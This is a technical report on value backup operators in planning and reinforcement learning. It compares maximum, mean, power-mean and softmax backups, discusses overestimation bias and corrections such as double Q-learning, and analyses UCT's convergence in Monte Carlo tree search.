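# Value backup operators in planning: maximum, mean, power mean and softmax

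## What a value backup does

In automated planning, a value backup is the rule that computes the value of a situation from the values of the actions available there. A program that plans by looking ahead estimates how good things will be several steps from now, then applies the rule repeatedly, working back one step at a time to the decision it has to make. The textbook rule takes the value of the best action. Other rules take an average over the actions, or a value between the average and the best. The choice of rule can change how quickly a program finds a good decision, and sometimes which decision it finds.

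### States, actions and the Bellman equation

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward for that transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Without this assumption, a planner could not assign a single value to a state, because the value would vary with the route taken to get there.

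The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. Chess and Go fit the model with γ = 1 and every move leading to exactly one position.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Given a policy π, the state value Vπ(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards, and the action value Qπ(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and follows π after that. An asterisk marks the values under the best possible policy. Two equations link them, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward:

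Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′)

V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s, a)

Together they form the Bellman optimality equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed this method of working backwards in the 1950s. For a fixed policy, the second line becomes an average, Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qπ(s, a), which weights each action's value by the probability that the policy chooses that action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives the optimality equation from the fixed-policy one by replacing this average with a maximum.

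Replacing the average over actions with the maximum is easy to justify when the planner knows the action values exactly. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no mix of actions yields more than the best action alone, which the agent can always choose. The optimal value of a state therefore equals the expected return from its best action, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. The argument also needs the later decisions to be optimal, so it relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting state.

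V∗ appears on both sides of the equations, so a planner cannot simply read off the answer. Value iteration solves them by repetition. It starts from any guess V₀ and computes

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ]

for every state, again and again. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the common name for this update, a Bellman backup, and the property that makes it work: each round multiplies the largest error over all states by at most γ. Two facts lie behind this. If no input to a maximum changes by more than some amount, the maximum itself changes by no more than that amount, and the same is true of an average over next states. Mathematicians call such an operator a non-expansion. Multiplying by γ then shrinks whatever difference is left. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws the standard conclusion from Banach's fixed-point theorem: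 the equation has exactly one bounded solution, and after k rounds the error is at most γᵏ times the error of the first guess. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds leave about half of one per cent of it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Value iteration goes through every state in every round and requires the transition probabilities. Neither is realistic for large problems. Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, according to Plaat. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) plans only for the agent's current state, working outward from it and using a simulator to sample what might happen.

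The search builds a tree with two alternating kinds of node. A state node stands for a state and stores an estimate of V. An action node stands for an action taken in that state and stores an estimate of Q. Below each action node come the state nodes for the outcomes that the simulator has produced. Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe each simulation in four steps:

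1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows a search policy down the tree, choosing an action at each state node, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds a new node there.
3. Simulation. It estimates the value of the new node, either by playing on with some simple policy to the end (a rollout) or by asking a trained neural network.
4. Backup. It carries the result back up along the path it came down, updating the values stored in each node.

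The value backup is the fourth step of Monte Carlo tree search. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) describes the search policy and the value backup as the two critical choices in designing such an algorithm.

Plaat illustrates the backup step with a small game in which the root has two moves, a and b. The first simulation tries a and wins, the second tries b and loses, and the third and fourth try a again and win. Each simulation adds one to the visit count of every node on its path, and a win also adds one to each node's win count. After four simulations, move a has three wins from three visits, move b has none from one, and the root has three from four. The root's value is therefore 0.75, even though move a has won every time. This value is the average of the two moves' values, weighted by how often the search tried each one, which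 is three quarters for a and one quarter for b. A maximum backup would have given the root a value of 1, based on only three games.

Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, reduces the four steps of MCTS to two operations, sampling a trajectory and updating running averages of the returns. Wu treats the rule for choosing actions during the search as a separate component, which a designer can replace without changing the update. This reduction holds only for the mean backup. If a planner backs up maxima instead, the resulting value need not be the average of any set of sampled returns, so the update is no longer the ordinary Monte Carlo one.

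Limiting the search depth introduces an error that does not depend on how the planner combines action values. If the search stops at depth H and uses a rollout policy's values V₀ there, even a perfect search finds only the value that H Bellman backups would produce from V₀. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) defines the search target this way and bounds its distance from the true action values at the root by γᴴ times the largest error in V₀. At γ = 0.9 and a depth of 20, that factor is about 0.12. Proofs about tree search often concern this depth-limited value, so a planner proven to "converge to the optimum" may still have this error.

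### Chance outcomes and choices

In a tree with random outcomes, the planner backs up values at two kinds of node. It combines the values of the states that followed at an action node, and the values of the actions at a state node. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) defines a separate backup function for each kind.

At action nodes there is almost no disagreement: the planner averages. In the Bellman equation the weights are the transition probabilities. In tree search the observed frequencies stand in for them, and the update is

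Q(s, a) = average reward + γ Σₛ′ [N(s′) / n(s, a)] V(s′)

where n(s, a) counts how often the search tried the action and N(s′) how often it then arrived in s′. The reason for averaging is that the agent has no say over chance. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 and a state worth 0, it is worth 0.5 before discounting, and a maximum here would credit the agent with luck it cannot arrange. Painter and colleagues compare a planner that uses a softmax over actions with one that uses the maximum, and the update at action nodes has the same form in both. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) likewise keeps a weighted average at the action nodes and mixes average and maximum at the state nodes only.

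Robust planning is an exception because it uses a worst-case average over next states. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) addresses simulators that differ somewhat from the real world. Among all transition probabilities within a set distance of the estimated ones, its planner uses those that give the lowest expected value. Each candidate value is still an average over next states, and how to combine values across actions remains a separate design choice.

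This report covers that second choice. It arises because the agent controls its actions, which is a reason to use the maximum, but the planner has only noisy estimates of their values and so has reason to be cautious.

### A running example

Take a state node with three actions. After 100 simulations through the node, the search has these figures:

| Action | Estimated value | Times tried |
|---|---|---|
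| A | 0.8 | 60 |
| B | 0.6 | 30 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 |

The maximum backup gives the node a value of 0.8. The mean backup weights each action's value by its share of the visits and gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.68. A plain average, which ignores the visits, gives 1.6 / 3 ≈ 0.533.

Such differences can change which action the planner chooses one level up, even when the simulations are the same. Suppose an action at the parent state leads to this node with certainty and no immediate reward, and that γ = 0.9. Its action value is then 0.72 under the maximum backup, 0.612 under the mean backup and 0.48 under the plain average. If a rival action at the parent is worth 0.65, the action leading to this node ranks first under the maximum backup and second under the other two.

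Which ranking is right depends on how accurate the estimates are. If 0.8 is close to A's true value, the maximum is right, since an agent that reaches the node will take A. But 0.8 is the highest of three noisy estimates, and picking the highest tends to select one that is too high. The mean tends to be too low, because it includes tries of B and C that a well-informed agent would never make.

### Estimating a value or changing it

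Suppose the search runs another 900 simulations through the node, all of them trying A, and the estimates don't change. The visit counts become 960, 30 and 10, and the mean backup rises from 0.68 to 0.788. More simulations like these would bring it arbitrarily close to 0.8, while the plain average would stay at 0.533.

In this search, the visit-weighted mean estimates the optimal value, which is the maximum over the three actions. It is off for now, but more simulations will correct it. The plain average is what the state is worth to an agent that picks among them at random. More simulations would only make the estimate of that value more precise.

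Whether an operator estimates the optimal value depends on the search policy as well as the operator's formula. The visit-weighted mean approaches the maximum only because the search tries the best action in a growing share of its simulations. If the search tried all three actions equally often, this mean would settle at 0.533 too. Proofs of convergence must therefore treat the backup and the search policy together. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024) do this for the power mean, an operator between the mean and the maximum, in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. They show that its estimates converge to the depth-limited optimal value under a suitable exploration rule.

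Painter and colleagues give a clear example of a backup changing the target, using a chain of ten states. In state d, the agent can stop and collect (10 − d)/10 or move on to the next state. Moving on from the tenth state ends the chain with a reward of 0.5. There is no discounting. The best plan is to stop in the first state for 0.9, since moving on can bring at most 0.8. They then solve the chain with the log-sum-exp backup, a softmax operator, at a temperature of 1 (the temperature, τ, sets how far such an operator is from the maximum). Stopping in the first state still has a value of 0.9, but moving on now has a value of about 2.74.

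The inflated figure comes from a bonus that this backup adds wherever the agent has a choice. At this temperature, a state with two actions worth exactly 0 gets a value of log 2, about 0.69. Moving on keeps more choices open, and the bonuses add up along the chain. The figure of 2.74 is the correct solution of the altered equation, not an estimation error. As simulations accumulate, a planner that uses this backup approaches 2.74 and ends up recommending the wrong first action. Such a planner is called inconsistent, because its recommendation does not become optimal as the number of simulations grows.

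Designers accept such a bonus deliberately because it encourages the search to explore. The log-sum-exp value is the optimum of a modified objective that adds a term for the policy's randomness to the reward. The distortion is also harmless when it leaves the order of the actions unchanged, which a low enough temperature ensures. But searching longer does not remove it. The 2022 paper by Dam and colleagues bounds the error of such planners by two terms, one that shrinks as visits to the root increase and a constant one proportional to the temperature.

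Most proposed operators belong to one of four families. The maximum backup returns the largest estimated action value. The mean backup returns the visit-weighted average and is used in UCT, the standard MCTS algorithm. The power mean raises the values to a power p, averages them, and takes the p-th root. It equals the mean at p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. The softmax operators combine the actions through exponentials of their values divided by the temperature, and at any fixed temperature above zero they generally change the target. Three different formulas share the name softmax, and they differ in whether the result lies above or below the maximum.

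## Why the maximum overestimates and the mean underestimates

A planner has only noisy estimates of the action values, so the backup has to estimate the largest of several unknown means from samples of each. Suppose a state has n actions with true values Q₁, …, Qₙ, and the planner has an estimate Q̂ᵢ of each. An estimate is unbiased if it equals the true value on average over many repetitions of the sampling. The overestimation bias of a backup is the average amount by which its result exceeds the largest true value.

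### The expected maximum

Even if every estimate is unbiased, their maximum is too high on average. The proof takes two lines:

maxⱼ Q̂ⱼ ≥ Q̂ᵢ for every action i, so E[maxⱼ Q̂ⱼ] ≥ E[Q̂ᵢ] = Qᵢ.

This holds for the best action too, so E[maxⱼ Q̂ⱼ] ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ.

The maximum's upward bias follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent or have any particular distribution. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the bias vanishes exactly when every action that is truly best is certain to have the highest estimate. Two equally good actions with independent noise violate this condition.

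The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. If their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the maximum is too high by 0.56σ on average for two actions, 0.85σ for three, 1.54σ for ten and 2.04σ for thirty. Van Hasselt also cites a general upper bound for n actions, √((n − 1)/n · Σσᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the variance of the estimate for action i. With equal variances the bound is σ√(n − 1), which is σ for two actions and 3σ for ten. In both cases, normal errors produce a little over half the worst possible bias.

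More samples reduce σ and therefore the bias. In the running example, three actions are tried 60, 30 and 10 times. If their true values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and a single simulation's return has a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum is too high by only about 0.002 on average. With a tenth of the simulations (6, 3 and 1), it is too high by about 0.09. The bias of the maximum is thus an estimation error, which the planner can reduce by searching longer.

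### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know the same effect as the optimizer's curse, a name that James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one that looks best should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates was biased. The size of the disappointment depends on how far apart the options are. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with equally spaced true values and estimates whose standard deviation is 1:

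| Gap between neighbouring options | Probability of choosing the best | Average disappointment | Average excess over the best option's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, and the chosen option is sometimes not the best one. The 2006 paper had printed the figures in the last column as the disappointment, which Smith and Winkler attributed to an error in their simulation. A direct calculation shows that those figures match the estimate's excess over the true value of the best option. This excess is the relevant quantity for a value backup, which is supposed to estimate the best action's value. It falls quickly as the options separate, to only 0.05 at a gap of two standard deviations.

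A planning tree applies the maximum many times, with averages over chance outcomes in between. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) considers a small tree in which chance selects a situation and the decision maker then picks between two options. Choosing the option with the higher estimate is sensible in each situation, but averaging those higher estimates over the situations overestimates the tree's value. Including more situations doesn't help, because the errors tend to have the same sign. One reader of the post had wondered why averaging unbiased quantities would give a biased result, and concluded that the choice depends on the same samples as the estimates, so it is random too.

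Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which adjusts each estimate towards a prior belief and adjusts noisier estimates more. This needs a sensible prior. Van Hasselt (2013) gives an example with two variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, two samples of each, and a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on each mean. The Bayesian estimate of the larger mean is 0.658 on average, although the true value is 0.5. The estimate is too high because, under this prior, the larger of two means is probably high, and two samples of each variable do little to correct that assumption.

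### How the bias compounds

The proof above assumed unbiased estimates, but after the first backup the estimates are biased. The next backup takes a maximum over values that are already too high and adds its own bias. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) worked out the consequences for Q-learning in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning is an algorithm that learns action values from experience. Each time an agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). This target is a maximum backup applied to a single observed outcome.

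Thrun and Schwartz assumed that a function approximator, such as a neural network, stores the values and adds an independent error to each, uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. If all n actions at s′ are equally good, the maximum is too high on average by

c = ε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

and the target by γc. The formula is easy to check. The largest of n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average, and stretching the interval to run from −ε to ε turns this into 2εn/(n + 1) − ε, which equals c. With five actions, c is two thirds of ε. If the actions differ, the bias is smaller, and it is zero when the error ranges of the best and second-best actions don't overlap. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be close to c in robot navigation, where many movements lead to similar places, and closer to zero in games, where few moves are good.

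To see how the bias builds up, suppose that the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal, and let qₖ be the average estimated value k steps before it. If each backup adds the full bias, then q₀ = 1 and qₖ₊₁ = γ(qₖ + c), which gives

qₖ = γᵏ + c(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ).

The first term is the correct value, and the second is the accumulated bias, which approaches cγ/(1 − γ) far from the goal. This limit is 9c at γ = 0.9 and 99c at γ = 0.99.

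Whether this ruins the policy depends on γ. With five actions and ε = 0.1, c is about 0.067. At γ = 0.9, the estimates fall from 1 at the goal towards 0.6 far away. The correct values fall towards 0, so the distant estimates are much too high, but states nearer the goal still have higher estimates and the agent walks towards it. At γ = 0.95, the estimates rise from 1 at the goal towards about 1.27 far away, so the agent prefers to move away. The preferred direction reverses at γ = 1/(1 + c), which is 0.9375 here.

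Full bias at every step is an extreme assumption, but even a single small overestimate can reverse the order of neighbouring states far from the goal, where discounting makes their values almost equal. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that ε must stay below about 0.0094, whatever the discount factor. They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle. Even with the best approximator, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one of the worse ones, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1. The theory assumes independent, uniform errors and deterministic moves. The robot task broke many of its assumptions, so the results support the general mechanism better than the exact thresholds.

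Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) removed the assumptions about the errors' distribution in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. Suppose that n actions have the same true value, that the errors in their estimates sum to zero, and that the mean squared error is C > 0. Then the maximum estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(n − 1)). With two actions, for example, one estimate must be √C too high and the other √C too low. The bound holds for any single set of estimates that meets these conditions, whether the errors come from random rewards, a poor approximation or anything else.

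Overestimates also tend to spread more easily than underestimates. Underestimating an inferior action leaves the maximum unchanged, but overestimating it by more than the gap between it and the best action raises the state's estimated value. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) builds a convergence theory on this asymmetry, bounding the positive and negative errors of Q-learning separately. The bound on positive errors can shrink more slowly than the bound on negative errors. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors need not behave this way in every run, though Lee constructs examples in which they do.

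### When the bias changes the decision

A bias that is the same for all actions does not affect which action the agent chooses. Adding a constant to every action value adds the same constant to their maximum, so the bias makes the state's estimated value wrong, but the same action still looks best.

The bias usually differs between actions, because they lead to states with different numbers of choices and different amounts of noise. Suppose the left action leads to a state with a single option, whose value of 0.5 the planner knows exactly. The right action leads to a state with ten options, each with a true value of 0.4, and the planner's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The left action is better, but the maximum of the ten estimates averages 0.4 + 1.54 × 0.1 ≈ 0.55, so a planner that backs up maxima will usually go right. With four times as many samples, the standard deviation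 halves, the average maximum falls to about 0.48, and the planner will usually go left.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver looked for such damage in Atari video games. They used DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores the action values in a deep neural network, and compared its predictions with the discounted rewards that the trained agent then collected. In their six example games, the predictions ended up too high, and in some cases vastly too high. Atari games in this set-up are deterministic, so random rewards can't be the cause of the overestimates. In the two games with the most extreme overestimates, the agent's score fell when the overestimation began. When the researchers reduced the bias, scores improved on several games, which is better evidence of harm than the timing.

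### The mean's opposite error

The mean's error comes from the inferior actions that it includes. If wᵢ is the share of simulations that tried action i, and Q∗ is the largest true action value, the bias of the mean backup is

−Σᵢ wᵢ (Q∗ − Qᵢ).

Each inferior action lowers the mean by the gap between its value and the best action's value, multiplied by its share of the visits. In the running example, assuming the estimates are exact, action B contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and action C contributes 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Together they make the mean 0.12 too low. C had a third as many visits as B but lowers the mean by the same amount because its value is three times as far below the best action's.

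The noise doesn't appear in this formula. Ten simulations divided 6, 3 and 1 among the actions give the same bias of −0.12 as a hundred divided 60, 30 and 10, because the bias shrinks only when visits shift towards the best action. But averaging cancels much of the noise. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) describes the plain average, which weights all actions equally, as having low variance but severe negative bias, which is −0.267 in the running example.

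Which error is larger depends on the gap between the actions' true values relative to the noise in their estimates. With two actions tried equally often, the maximum and the mean are off by the same amount on average when the gap is about 0.6 times the standard deviation of each estimate. The mean is closer on average for smaller gaps, and the maximum for larger ones. The noise is large early in a search, which favours the mean. Later, the maximum becomes more accurate than the mean unless the search has concentrated its visits on the best action. Rémi Coulom observed both errors in a Go program in 2006.

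### Choosing with one sample and evaluating with another

The maximum is biased because it uses the same estimates both to choose an action and to value it. An action whose estimate is too high by chance is more likely to be chosen, and the error then raises the state's estimated value. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) separates the two uses. His double estimator splits the samples at random into two sets, A and B. It finds the action with the highest average in set A and returns that action's average in set B.

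Set B's samples are independent of the choice made with set A, so they give an unbiased estimate of the chosen action's value. But the chosen action may not be the best one. If pᵢ is the probability that set A selects action i, the expected result is Σᵢ pᵢQᵢ, a weighted average of the true values, which can't exceed the largest of them. The double estimator is therefore too low on average whenever set A might select an inferior action. It is unbiased when all actions are equally good, which is the worst case for the maximum.

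Van Hasselt demonstrated the difference with roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or leave the table for a payoff of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates with γ = 0.95, standard Q-learning's estimates were above $22 for every bet. With a learning rate that shrinks more slowly, they were still above $9. Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables of values and uses each to evaluate the actions chosen by the other, came close to the correct values much sooner. Q-learning's bias persisted after 100,000 updates of each bet, unlike the deliberate optimism that makes an agent explore, which applies to actions it has rarely tried.

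A second experiment used a small grid in which each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning found much better policies than Q-learning, but its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate after 10,000 steps. The error in a state's estimated value is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the decisions.

### Is there an unbiased estimator?

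No estimator of the maximum is unbiased for every possible set of true values. Van Hasselt (2013) credits this result to Blumenthal and Cohen (1968) for two normal distributions and to Dhariyal and colleagues (1985) for any number of actions and a wider class of distributions. The average result of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly as the true values change, but the graph of the true maximum has a kink where one action overtakes another as the best, so no smooth curve can match it everywhere.

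*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value through Gaussian Approximation* (D'Eramo, Nuara and Restelli, 2016) proposes the weighted estimator as a compromise between these two biases. It returns Σᵢ wᵢQ̂ᵢ, where wᵢ is the estimated probability that action i has the highest average. To calculate these probabilities, the method treats each average as normally distributed around its observed value, with a spread that depends on the observed variance and the number of samples. In the running example, again with a standard deviation of 0.5 per simulation, the weights are about 0.96 for A, 0.04 for B and almost nothing for C. The result is 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the mean backup, which weights each action by how often the search tried it rather than by the evidence that it is best. As samples accumulate, the weights of inferior actions go to zero, so the weighted estimator converges to the optimal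 value.

D'Eramo and colleagues proved that its bias always lies between those of the double estimator and the maximum. For two actions with equally many samples and normal errors, the biases can be calculated exactly. The table gives them in units of the standard deviation of one estimate:

| Gap between the actions | Maximum | Plain average | Double estimator | Weighted estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
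| 0 | +0.56 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.25 | −0.20 | +0.19 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.50 | −0.31 | +0.04 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −1.00 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −1.50 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

D'Eramo and colleagues compared three estimators and found that the weighted estimator has the smallest bias for gaps between about 0.5 and 1.8, the double estimator below that range, and the maximum above it. The double estimator's bias is still substantial at a gap of 2 because each choice uses only half the data. This also makes the double estimator noisier than the other two.

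Van Hasselt's 2013 paper shows the same dependence in a simulated advertising problem, where the task is to estimate the click rate of the best advertisement. With 30 advertisements, click rates spread between 2% and 5%, and 300,000 visitors, the maximum was the most accurate method, ahead of several that separate choice from evaluation. It was the least accurate when the number of advertisements rose to 3,000 with the same number of visitors, which left a hundredth as many samples for each advertisement and many more advertisements with click rates close to the best.

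Waltz and Okhrin let the user choose a compromise between the maximum and the mean by setting a significance level. Their estimator tests whether each action is significantly worse than the one with the highest estimate, discards those that are, and averages the estimates of the rest with equal weight. At a significance level of 0.5, only the top action remains, which gives the maximum. As the level approaches zero, the test discards fewer actions and the result approaches the plain average of all of them. The power mean and softmax operators have no such test, and their formulas use only the values and, for the power mean, the visit counts.

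### Recent corrections in learned value functions

Most work on this bias since 2015 concerns value functions that an agent learns with a neural network. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver's correction, Double DQN, selects the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy that the algorithm already keeps. The copy has many of the same errors, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trains two value functions that evaluate each other's choices, as in the 2010 algorithm. The two functions share most of one network but learn from different batches of experience. On 57 Atari games, this version overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on 47.

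In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on one state with 20 to 80 actions, all with an average reward of zero. Q-learning's values were too high and Double Q-learning's too low, and both errors grew with the number of actions. The double estimator is unbiased for equally good actions when samples are independent, but here the agent used its current estimates to decide what to try next. An action with poor early rewards gets few further tries, so its estimate tends to stay too low, which probably explains at least part of Double Q-learning's negative bias. Tree search also uses its current estimates to choose what to sample.

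Li and colleagues propose a correction that uses two tables of values. The K actions with the highest values in the first table form a shortlist, and the estimate is the second table's highest value among those actions. This is Double Q-learning when K = 1 and an ordinary maximum over the second table when the shortlist includes every action. Increasing K between these extremes gradually moves the bias from negative to positive, though the best K depends on the problem.

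In multi-agent learning, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. *QSIM* (2026) replaces the maximum with an average that weights actions by their similarity to the greedy one. In several scenarios from the video game StarCraft, its estimates were closer to the agents' actual returns than the estimates of QMIX, a standard method that uses the maximum.

Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, change the backup as training proceeds. In a small test problem, they found that maximum backups reached the optimal values sooner than averages over the current policy, which can't rise until the policy improves. When they added noise to the values, the maximum backups settled too high, while the averages were barely affected. Their method combines the two:

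target = r + γ [ w maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

The weight w falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. By the end, the policy should almost always choose good actions, so the average over its choices should no longer be far below the maximum. The visit-weighted mean in tree search approaches the optimal value for the same reason.

In robot control, an action can be any combination of continuous motor commands, so Omura and colleagues can't compute the maximum directly. They instead use a loss function that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, and gradually make the two penalties equal. On ten simulated locomotion tasks, this raised the average scores of two standard algorithms, TD3 from 493 to 740 and SAC from 658 to 746. The gains come from both faster early learning and lower bias later, so they don't measure the effect of removing overestimation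 alone.

Another approach keeps the backup but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) trains a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of the one-step target, then lowers the next action's value by a fixed multiple of that standard deviation. Özalp proves that, for a softmax backup, the overestimation is at most proportional to the variance, and that a large enough multiple prevents it. The method needs only one value network, whereas most competing methods train two or more.

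Özalp acknowledges that the penalty also makes the agent risk-averse. The standard deviation includes the randomness of rewards and transitions, which doesn't go away with more data, so an action with variable outcomes keeps a lower value than a steady one with the same average. The double and weighted estimators converge to the optimal value as samples accumulate, but a permanent penalty of this kind changes the value that the agent is estimating.

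## Mean and maximum backups in Monte Carlo tree search

The standard algorithm that backs up means is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006.

### How UCT works

UCT treats every state node as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, from which a player wants to win as much as possible in total. At a node that the search has visited N times, UCT picks the action with the highest score

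Q(s, a) + C √(ln N / n(s, a))

where n(s, a) counts the tries of action a. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. The formula comes from the bandit algorithm UCB1, for which Dam and colleagues give C = √2. In the running example, the scores are 1.19 for A, 1.15 for B and 1.16 for C, so UCT tries A next. The scores are close because UCT tends to even them out: each try of an action lowers its bonus, and the bonuses of the other actions grow.

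When the simulation ends, UCT adds its return G, the discounted sum of rewards from that action onwards, to a running average:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (G − Q(s, a)) / n(s, a)

The state's value is then the visit-weighted mean of its action values.

This mean tends to the optimal value for two reasons. The bonus of a neglected action grows without limit, so UCT never stops trying any action. But once the estimates have settled, UCT picks an action whose value is Δ below the best only while its bonus is at least Δ. That limits its visits to about C² ln N / Δ², a vanishing share of N. If the estimates in the running example were exact and UCT kept the three scores equal, the visits would divide as follows:

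| Simulations | Visits to A, B and C | Mean backup | Shortfall from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63, 27, 10 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 845, 129, 26 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 9,646, 310, 44 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

In a finite tree, the same reasoning applies level by level. When the values at the bottom converge, visits one level up concentrate on the best action, and the values at that level converge too.

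### Why the mean is slow

The returns of an action in a tree come from a search that is still improving, whereas a slot machine's average payout is fixed. Action choices below that action are almost random in early simulations, but the returns from these simulations count as much in the average as those from later simulations.

Suppose the first 100 returns of an action average 0.3, because the search has not yet found the right follow-up, and all later returns average 0.9. The action's estimate is 0.6 after 200 tries, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.89 after 6,000. If another action is worth 0.7, the better action needs 200 good returns before its estimate catches up. Until then UCT tries it only because of the exploration bonus, so those 200 tries may take a long time. The delay can occur at every level of the tree, and on some chain-shaped problems it makes UCT impractically slow.

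A single very bad return can have a similar effect. Keller and Helmert (2013) point out in *Trial-Based Heuristic Tree Search for Finite Horizon MDPs* that one try of a poor action can distort a good state's value for many simulations. If the best action is worth 0 and one exploratory try of another action returns −100, the state's mean is still 0.1 too low after 1,000 visits. A maximum backup excludes the poor action's value as soon as another action has a higher estimate.

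### The gap in UCT's convergence proof

The argument above shows what value the mean converges to, but not how fast. To bound the error after a given number of simulations, a proof also has to limit how likely the averages are to be far from their final values. The 2006 proof relied on exponential concentration, which means that the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially as the number of visits increases. This holds for independent, bounded rewards at the bottom of the tree.

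*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) explains why the proof fails higher up the tree. One of the proof's lemmas requires a kind of independence that the returns lack, because each simulation chooses its actions based on earlier ones. A better lemma would probably not fix the proof, because Audibert and colleagues had shown in 2009 that UCB's regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action, has only polynomial concentration even when the payouts are fixed and independent. A few unlucky returns can make the best action look poor, and a logarithmic bonus grows so slowly that the algorithm may then neglect that action for a very long time.

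Shah and colleagues replace the exponential assumption with a weaker one. In its simplest form, the average of s returns misses its limit by more than z/√s with probability at most β/z^ξ, where β and ξ are constants. They then use the bonus

β^(1/ξ) · t^(1/4) / s^(1/2)

for an action tried s times in t simulations. Setting z = β^(1/ξ) t^(1/4) in the assumption shows that the average misses by more than this bonus with probability at most t^(−ξ/4), so large errors become rare as the search goes on.

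Shah and colleagues prove that the node's own average then satisfies a bound of the same form, with ξ/4 − 1 in place of ξ. The argument can be repeated up to the root, but this requires much stronger bounds lower in the tree. For an exponent of 2 at the root, the exponents one, two and three levels below must be 12, 52 and 212. Independent bounded rewards at the bottom satisfy the assumption for any finite ξ, though the constants in the result depend heavily on the depth.

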